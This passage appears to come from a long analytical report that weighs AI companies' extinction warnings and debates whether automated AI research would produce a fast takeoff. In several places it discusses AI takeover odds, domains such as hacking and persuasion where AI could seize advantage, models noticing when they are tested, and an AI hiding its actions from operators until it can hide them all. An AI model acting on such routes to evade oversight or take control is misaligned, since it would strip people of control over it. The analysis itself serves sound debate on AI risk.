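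Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon while keeping his job. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Both men said that current models could not cause extinction. Their statements are good evidence that people at Anthropic really are afraid. They are much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because nobody can check a figure like 10 percent against past cases and the laboratories tend to attract people who already hold such views.

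Some people who warn of extinction have never worked for these companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, stayed in academia. Critics answer that outside experts often share funding and friends with the companies' staff. This criticism has some basis, since Open Philanthropy has paid for a good deal of AI safety research and Anthropic commissioned METR's report on its own acceleration. People also move between the laboratories. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Coxon worked at both.

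Shared ties do not make experts wrong, but they make agreement among them weaker evidence than it appears. In the earlier example, one disinterested speaker raised belief from 20 to 69 percent. A second speaker who reached the same view independently would raise it to about 95 percent. If the second had adopted the view from the first, belief should stay at 69 percent.

### Calls to slow down

A company's request for a slowdown should count for more than a boast, because a slowdown could reduce its own sales. In September, Amodei called for stronger testing, independent evaluators, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reports that he was supported by Hassabis and by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic. Altman promised independent evaluators the kind of access to OpenAI's systems that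 employees have.

Critics say a slowdown can favour whoever is ahead. If every company must wait three months before its next model, the leader keeps its place and spends less defending it. But Anthropic was not clearly ahead when Amodei published his essay. thezvi describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch in which the company struggled against OpenAI. One could say instead that Anthropic wanted time to catch up. Self-interest could explain a call to slow down from any company, leading or trailing, so the call is weak evidence of that motive.

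A better objection is that Anthropic asked everyone to slow down but has not offered to do so alone, so it gives up nothing until the others agree. Its offer to admit independent evaluators is more convincing because Anthropic made it without waiting for its rivals, and an outsider with an employee's access might find something the company would prefer to keep private.

### The share prospectus

The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss extinction with little risk, since doing so set it apart from its competitors. A prospectus carries more risk because the company's officers and directors sign the filing, large banks underwrite the sale, and shareholders can sue if the document misstates or omits something important.

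Anthropic told investors that AI's contribution to its research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", Boston 25 News reports. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, according to CBS News. In a draft that Reuters saw before publication, the company admitted that models may notice when someone is testing them, which limits what its safety tests can show. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites Reuters' view that few if any companies had ever suggested to investors that their product could lead to human extinction.

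Critics answer that prospectuses list every risk. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Shareholders may sue if a company fails to mention a danger, but they have little reason to complain if it mentions one that never materialises. Lawyers therefore add risks freely, and listing a risk shows only that somebody thought it possible. Legal liability discourages false optimism more than excessive warnings, so Anthropic's statements about its plans for self-improvement deserve more weight than its warnings.

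The warnings did not visibly deter investors either. After regulators cleared the offering on 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that this was above the target range of $70 to $78 and that the shares rose another 17 percent on their first day.

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value had fallen earlier in the autumn, from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* links the fall first to a briefing on Anthropic's finances and then to a sharp drop in technology shares. Some investors may even have liked the warnings, since Anthropic presents itself as the company best placed to handle the danger. When it wrote the warnings, Anthropic could not have known how investors would react, but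 they are still weak evidence of what its executives privately believe. They do show that Anthropic did not tell shareholders there was nothing to fear while warning the public of extinction.

### Interests on the other side

Some of the people who play down the danger have just as much money at stake. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large AI models. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* puts Nvidia's value at roughly $5 trillion and its latest quarterly revenue at $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CBS in September that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also accused people who warn of the danger of wanting relief from existing laws.

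Huang's accusation deserves the same scrutiny as the ones against the laboratories. None of Amodei's four requests would by itself excuse a company from paying for harm its products cause. But Huang has a point in that an industry-wide slowdown might well need an exemption from competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He also has a clear interest of his own, because a slowdown could reduce orders for chips. He replies that Nvidia's value depends on the safe use of AI, which may be true, but Anthropic could say the same about itself.

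Amazon has also declined to support an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic has a contract to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times.

Suppose an executive like Huang has a 0.9 probability of denying that a fast takeoff is coming if the denial is true, and a 0.6 probability if it is false. (Huang himself denied only a different claim, that AI would end the world by 2030.) Hearing the denial should lower a listener's belief in a takeoff from 20 percent to about 14. A listener who also heard the announcement in the first example would be back at exactly 20 percent. Quoting Huang against Amodei, or the reverse, therefore does very little to settle whether a takeoff is coming. Authors have interests too, since *The AI Con* would sell badly if readers rejected its thesis.

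Huang is also a counterexample to the claim in *AGI Hype* that anyone with a stake in the AI industry would rationally push for policies about AGI. The critics can answer that fear helps a laboratory that wants to look trustworthy but does not help a company that sells chips to all the laboratories. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the argument to particular companies.

### Cynical, biased or accurate

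*AGI Hype* is right that nobody can observe intentions directly, but different intentions should lead to different behaviour. Executives might not believe their own predictions. They might believe them because of who they are, whom they work with and what they own, or because they have seen good evidence.

| | Cynical | Sincere but biased | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private documents | Calmer than public statements | At least as alarmed as public statements | Equally alarmed, with measurements that outsiders can confirm |
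| Hiring | Belief in takeoff matters little | Mostly people who already believed | Believers, and sceptics whom the evidence converted |
| Spending | On whatever sells now | Large bets on self-improvement | The same bets, which pay off roughly on time |
| When safety costs money | Safety gives way unless people are watching | Safety sometimes wins, but staff find reasons to keep racing | Much the same |

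People who sincerely expect a takeoff will behave in similar ways whether they are right or wrong. Their conduct can therefore help us judge whether they are sincere, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a takeoff is coming.

Few of the companies' private documents are public. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private, and that he heard colleagues at Anthropic speak of "crunch time" and the "endgame". METR found that Anthropic's public report had understated how far AI was speeding up its research. A company that was cynically exaggerating would do the opposite. The evidence on OpenAI is less favourable. Its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but *AGI Hype* cites leaked documents that require only performance comparable to that of humans. OpenAI's agreement with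 Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by profit instead of ability. A contract needs a definition that a court can apply, but both changes would also make it easier for OpenAI to announce that it had achieved AGI.

Coxon says that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well, while many people at OpenAI have not really taken them in. Hubinger's position is also evidence that Anthropic is not cynical, since a company that was only pretending to be afraid would have little use for a senior researcher who tells the public it has no plan. But bias would also produce a staff of sincere believers. It would be more informative to know how many people joined as sceptics and changed their minds because of what they saw.

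Anthropic's spending shows that it expects enormous growth. It can't cancel most of its cloud computing contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Executives who didn't believe in the boom would be reckless to sign such contracts, though they might sign them if they expected only strong sales of ordinary software. Anthropic's founders have also kept nearly all their shares. They sold about 23.6 million in the offering for just under $2 billion, and their remaining stake is worth about $150 billion at the offer price. This is only mild evidence of sincerity, because selling much more would have alarmed buyers. The stake also gives the founders a very large financial reason to believe in the company's future.

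Safety work got a much smaller share, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The draft prospectus gave no figure for total safety spending. Some safety research needs little computing power, so 6 percent may understate the effort, but it is still low for a company whose head of alignment science puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than one in ten.

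Anthropic has a mixed record when safety conflicts with business. The company says it is taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. But it loosened its safety policy in 2026, arguing that its rivals would press ahead regardless. According to thezvi, a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, so the company can't easily blame its shareholders for that choice.

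Coxon's own explanation is that the staff fear what will happen if someone else wins. He described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helps people at Anthropic justify going faster. This suggests sincere bias more than cynicism, at least at Anthropic, because cynics would not need to convince themselves that going faster was justified.

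## The case for a fast takeoff

Sincere people can be wrong, so the case for a fast takeoff needs an argument that holds whoever makes it. That argument has four premises, and a sceptic can deny any of them:

1. AI research is work that AI can automate.
2. Developers can copy automated researchers in large numbers and run them fast.
3. The extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
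4. Skill at AI research carries over to other fields.

If the argument fails, the result depends on where it fails. If AI can do only part of the research, people continue to set the pace. If extra copies of the AI add little, a laboratory running a million of them moves hardly any faster than it would with a thousand. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the automated workforce, progress speeds up for a while and then slows. And if skill at AI research does not carry over to other fields, the laboratory ends up with a system that is extraordinarily good at AI engineering but cannot treat a patient or run a factory.

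### From one machine to a laboratory full of researchers

I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in his 1965 essay "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI*, 2026), and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

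Good defined his machine as surpassing people at everything, so he did not have to ask whether skill at designing machines carries over to medicine or politics. He also did not say how quickly the machines would improve. If each machine were 10 percent better than the last but took twice as long to design, the machines would keep improving without an explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of superintelligence, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the speed of a takeoff depends on the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". A mind can use its thinking to get faster hardware, more hardware or better methods of thinking, each of which lets it think more. If each unit of gain produces more than one further unit, the gains keep growing. If it produces only half a unit, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on,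 and the total never exceeds 2.

Part of Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and is organized in much the same way, yet humans can do vastly more. He inferred that improvements to brains had not run into steeply diminishing returns, at least over that range. But people also have language, which lets them accumulate knowledge over generations, so differences in the brain may explain only part of the gap. Yudkowsky knew that his evidence was open to dispute, and he proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve that could be tested against history. Economists who model takeoffs now do roughly this.

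Present models do not fit well with the popular picture from those years, in which a single program rewrites its own code and grows smarter by the hour. A model consists of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to make it much smarter by editing them directly. To get a better model, a laboratory's staff think of changes, test them in small experiments, assemble data and train a new one, often for months.

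Later authors therefore imagine AI taking over the jobs in such a laboratory. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In this scenario, automated researchers improve training methods, data and model designs to get more capability out of the laboratory's existing chips, without waiting for new chip factories.

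In the newer version of the argument, the AI can start out less capable. Good's machine had to surpass every human, whereas an automated researcher only has to match a good human one, because developers can then run many copies. But each round of improvement now requires experiments and training runs, which take time and computing power. The AI policy essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The forecast rests on the stated assumption that much of AI research is software engineering, which AI already does well.

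### The *AI 2027* scenario

The best-known account of such a laboratory is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and assigns a research speed-up to each generation of its models. A speed-up of 3 means the company finds better algorithms three times as fast as it would without AI.

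In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. They write code quickly but cannot manage long projects, so people still plan the work. By January 2027, a model called Agent-2 has tripled the pace. It is almost as good as the best human engineers at building and running experiments, but only as good as a weaker researcher at deciding which experiments to run.

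In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and surpasses every human programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best programmers at thirty times human speed. Research still moves only four times as fast as it would without AI, because programming is just one part of it. Even when writing code takes almost no effort, the company has to wait for experiments to finish and for people to choose the next ones.

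By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. About 300,000 copies run at roughly 50 times human thinking speed, and the company makes about a year of normal progress every week. A workforce that large would speed up research much more if it had enough computing power for all its experiments. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence around the end of the year.

The scenario allows for bottlenecks and still ends in an explosion. Its largest jump is from a 4-fold speed-up in March to a 50-fold speed-up in September. The number of copies grows by only half in that time, so most of the jump must come from faster thinking and better research judgement. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked that judgement. A reader who thinks AI will take five years to acquire it can accept the scenario up to March and reject the rest. Kokotajlo later lengthened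 his timeline, but METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 led him to expect superintelligence in 2027 again.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by researchers at Forethought, makes a more general argument than *AI 2027*, which tells a story about one company. It argues from growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the effort that AI could contribute grows far faster. Each year, developers acquire about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these changes let developers run about 25 times as many AI researchers as the year before.

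Forethought supports the claim of a tenfold fall in cost with past prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure a model's text. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 per million, or one five-hundredth as much.

Growth at that rate makes little difference until AI's contribution to research rivals that of people. Suppose human researchers and AI each contribute 100 units of effort in some year. A year later people contribute 104 and AI contributes 2,500, so the total has grown thirteenfold. Forethought concludes that such growth would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate, it imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place within a decade. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes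 to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

The calculation assumes that the trends will last until AI matches human researchers, and that 25 times as many researchers are worth 25 times as much. The futurist Ramez Naam disputes the second assumption in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that more agents solve more problems at once, but that the benefit of adding agents to a single hard problem often shrinks very quickly. Forethought answers part of this objection in advance by arguing that developers could spend the same computing power on fewer but cleverer AI researchers, and that in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues.

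Forethought expects some sciences to speed up more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology rely largely on reasoning and simulation, so AI could advance them quickly. Drug development and high-energy physics depend on slow or expensive experiments and would gain less. The claim of a century of technological progress in a decade also leaves open how long AI itself would take to go from human level to superintelligence, which could be a small part of that decade or most of it.

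### The paper of September 2026

In September 2026, 22 researchers made a more guarded case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind current AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Four of the 22 list an AI developer or Microsoft among their employers, so the paper does not reflect only the industry's view.

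The authors' evidence on automation is mostly recent. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of the debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that last months, and the authors ask readers to take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

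They estimate that once AI matches an expert AI researcher, at running costs like today's, one leading developer could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. To show that this would matter, they argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers as today. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its staff would leave much of its computing power idle, while one with ten times as many researchers would have them waiting for time on the same machines.

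Chan and colleagues then consider four obstacles to an explosion, and their evidence is uneven:

- **Harder ideas.** Researchers have needed more and more labour to keep up the same rate of progress in fields from farming to computer chips. Estimates from three areas of AI research suggest that an automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome this. If those returns lasted and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, and a year's worth would take about five weeks. The authors describe the data as limited and the models as stylised.
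- **Computing power and data.** If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the little evidence available suggests that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do have to grow that way. The supply of text on the internet will also grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace, though models can learn mathematics and programming from their own checked attempts.
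- **Tasks that resist automation.** In a theoretical model, fast enough automation gets round them. The authors have no measurements of which tasks these are or how much they would hold research back.
- **Slow processes.** A large training run can take three months or more. A laboratory that had to complete one for each generation could produce at most four generations a year, however clever its researchers were. Improving a model after its main training may help, but the authors do not know by how much.

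Hinton, Bengio and the others also concede that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably close. AI might become superhuman at cyberattacks and mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, and even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments and supply chains remained slow. They conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion and that the evidence so far does not rule it out, but they do not forecast that one will happen.

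### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra came closer to such a forecast in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), published on 6 November, the day after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. It found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra argues, in four steps, that AI must therefore be speeding up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

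Capability depends on algorithms and the amount of computation used in training. AI has sped up work on algorithms, but the supply of computation has kept growing at its old rate. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they normally provide two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

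Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra combines the two using a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas and assumes that they matter equally. The pace of progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, a laboratory needs more labour just to maintain it, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar speed-up, of about 12 times.

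The last step in the argument is that AI progress compounds, because better AI makes researchers faster and they then build the next improvement sooner. If that continues, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

She calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for two-thirds, the same doubling of progress would have taken only about 3 to 5 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The estimate's agreement with the staff's figure is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

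Cotra's assumptions also imply that AI has much further to go. If algorithms provide half of all progress, the first doubling of the pace took 9 times the original labour. A second doubling, to four times the original pace, requires algorithms to improve 7 times as fast as they originally did, which takes 49 times the original labour. On Forethought's figures, the AI workforce could grow that much in little more than a year, but Cotra thinks Anthropic could probably not have reached its present speed by hiring any number of people. If she is right, more copies alone will not be enough, and the next models will also have to be better researchers. They may well be, but METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled does not show how much better they will be.

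### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano's opinion carries unusual weight because he had been the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures and a long interview, speaking for himself, and his forecast alarmed many people who had followed his earlier work.

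In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano estimated "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development continues on its current path and nobody slows down. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He gave a lower probability for an AI takeover within the year, nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and a good deal higher if developers took no precautions that significantly slowed them.

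Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said that no quantitative model or set of similar past events could supply a probability of takeover, so any figure is a subjective opinion. He put the chance at about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought much of the danger was more than a year away.

Paul Christiano's move away from gradualism is smaller than it may appear. In 2018 he already gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He also expected weaker systems to change the world noticeably before the most powerful ones arrived, and AI that writes most of a laboratory's code at least partly fits that expectation. thezvi writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, except for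 the timing.

By his own test, however, the timing does conflict with his old view. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, so if superintelligence arrived by November 2027 and then doubled output within a year, the takeoff would count as fast.

Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, is much less confident than Christiano, but he still gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo, speaking alongside him in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), put the chance above 50 percent.

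### The premises compared

Automation has the best evidence of the four premises, because outsiders can at least partly observe it, but it is still uncertain whether AI can do the whole job. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. People would therefore remain a bottleneck even when AI does every task that anyone can write down. There is little technical doubt about copying, since a model is a file, but it is unclear how much the copies add.

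The argument depends most on the premise that extra research speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. If this is false, fully automating research would produce a burst of progress that fades, possibly before reaching superintelligence. The evidence on this premise is indirect and close to evenly balanced. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran simulations with recent data on AI progress, and software progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of them.

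The claim that skill at AI research carries over to other fields has the least evidence behind it. An AI researcher can change a training method, run a test and learn from the result, often within hours, and laboratories have plenty of their own records to learn from. A surgeon or a diplomat gets slower and more ambiguous feedback. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, people who expect a fast takeoff think automated researchers will solve this problem by inventing a way for AI to learn from as few examples as a person needs, after which it could pick up new fields with little real-world data. On this account, the first automated researchers would lack the general skill and would have to discover how to create it. Nobody has shown that they could do so within months.

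An AI could take over without mastering every field. In his lectures, Christiano listed hacking, persuasion, politics, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where AI could have an advantage over people. Hacking is close to what AI researchers already do, and a model can practise it inside a data centre. Persuasion and building weapons involve people and materials outside the data centre, so a takeover would still depend partly on skills that progress in AI research may not provide.

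## The case for gradual technical progress

People who doubt a fast takeoff on technical grounds hold at least three views. Some think AI improves in many small steps, so slightly weaker systems will already be in use when any powerful system arrives. Others think each improvement takes more effort than the last. Still others think language models, the systems behind the present boom, will never reach human-level intelligence, however much companies spend on them.

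People can accept some parts of the case for gradual progress without accepting all of it. Christiano defended gradual progress for years, and he now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end can still expect a fast takeoff from whatever replaces them.

### Many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual progress in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky. He expected AI to change the world as farming and industry had. Astral Codex Ten explains his view that in an industrial revolution, people improve many technologies over decades, and each one gives others something to build on. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, but industrialisation did not happen on any single day. Yudkowsky expected the whole AI transition to take between a few hours and a few years.

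Hanson's position depends on his view of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes the intelligence of insects as largely the ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. If human intelligence is similar, no single discovery can raise all abilities at once. Developers would have to improve thousands of skills. Because rival teams copy or buy each other's improvements, no team would get far ahead.

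Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, lists three assumptions that the fast-takeoff view has to make. An AI trying to improve itself must find a method far faster than any before it, the method must work on a very wide range of tasks, and it must keep working through gains of many orders of magnitude. If each assumption independently had a one in three chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 4 percent. But Hanson is describing a single program that makes one great discovery. An automated laboratory with a million researchers might instead make a huge number of small improvements very quickly.

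Language models fit Hanson's account only in part. One training method has produced systems that translate, write software and answer legal questions, which is surprising if intelligence is a collection of separate skills. He also expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains. But several companies have built models of similar ability within months of one another, as expected if improvements spread between teams.

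In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take a related view from inside Google. They reject the idea of one enormous mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence, and expect AI to be plural, social and entangled with people. AI of this kind need not be slow, since a large group of agents also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

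Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" argues for gradual progress without relying on Hanson's theory of intelligence. If someone can build a powerful system this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and it would have been useful enough to sell. Developers are always looking for ways to make AI more useful, so they should find the large, easy gains early. Astral Codex Ten compares a sudden jump in AI to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and goes from almost no sales to millions overnight. The company's sales can jump like this only because nobody had been trying to sell anything. For the same reasons, Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that was great at it.

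His best evidence is the history of other inventions. Chess programs, ships and computers improved along fairly smooth curves, and British output shows no obvious jump at the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky gave counterexamples such as the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin. No currency a year before Bitcoin had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage. He grants that every invention has precursors, but says that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have less than 10 percent of the effect. He gives the example of the first nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical but was of little use at that point. Likewise, an AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait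 until it can hide everything before it acts.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. The number of neurons grew by about the same factor from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees as from chimpanzees to humans, Yudkowsky said, but only the second step led to spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies do select AI for usefulness and would not leave such a large ability undeveloped. Yudkowsky answered that a small change to a brain had still produced very broad ability, so developers might stumble on a similar change. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the example should not count for much.

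Events since 2021 have partly supported both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Weaker systems have proved valuable, as Christiano expected and Anthropic's revenue shows. Self-improvement has also gone through a mediocre stage, in which AI does part of the research and people do the rest. But Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual course until just before the end, and so far it has.

Smooth progress can also be extremely fast. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in only a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of progress is constant.

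Small steps let people test safety methods on systems slightly below human level, and they let governments see what is coming. If the change is sudden, the methods have to be ready before anyone has a system to try them on. Gradual progress guarantees some warning, but the warning could be short. If the IQ in the example tripled every month, the transformative step from 66 to 200 would take a month.

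### Each improvement costs more

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, allows that AI may come close to human intelligence but disputes what believers in a singularity expect next, which is usually machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years.

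Many models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that such fast growth tends not to last. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

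The main reason to expect AI to slow down in the same way is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish are caught first and the harder ones remain. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes research finding that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Automating the researchers does not remove the problem, because machines are also left with the harder ideas.

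Physical limits add to the case for gradual progress. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Experiments also take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for discoveries by testing hypotheses. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units of time when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long. The simulation assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so it can't show whether a more intelligent scientist would design a faster one. The result also supports gradual progress less strongly in AI research than in medicine, because Luuk accepts that purely digital work largely escapes this limit.

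Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power produce only modest increases in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

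However, this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that each equal step multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, and a player 400 points ahead is a ten to one favourite. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had. METR has since offered the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete, though one can dispute whether it measures intelligence.

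Believers in a fast takeoff have offered weak evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately more intelligent machine. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did, so skill at designing machines is not the same as intelligence.

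A stronger reply to the fishing argument is that research can keep up its pace if the number of researchers grows fast enough. In Thorstad's own example, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry spent so much more on research. Forethought estimates that the AI research workforce could grow 25-fold in a year. If each extra AI contributed as much as an extra person, that growth would more than offset the decline in productivity that chip research saw over 43 years.

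The discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), a reply to sceptics such as Thorstad, considered how much extra copies of an AI are worth. A critic objected that two people bring different training and ideas, while two copies of an AI are the same. One author answered with an imaginary researcher, Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to take weaker and weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original, and the copies could retrain in different subjects. The critic thought a company made up of Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. Both points seem right at different scales. Ten copies of an excellent researcher may well be worth more than ten new employees, but it is hard to believe that a million copies would be worth more than a million new employees.

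Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis, which they think is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. Such a version is mathematically possible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If a quantity *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the curve never becomes vertical. Ord agrees with sceptics that vertical growth is harder to get than recent models imply, because the time to produce each new generation would have to shrink towards zero.

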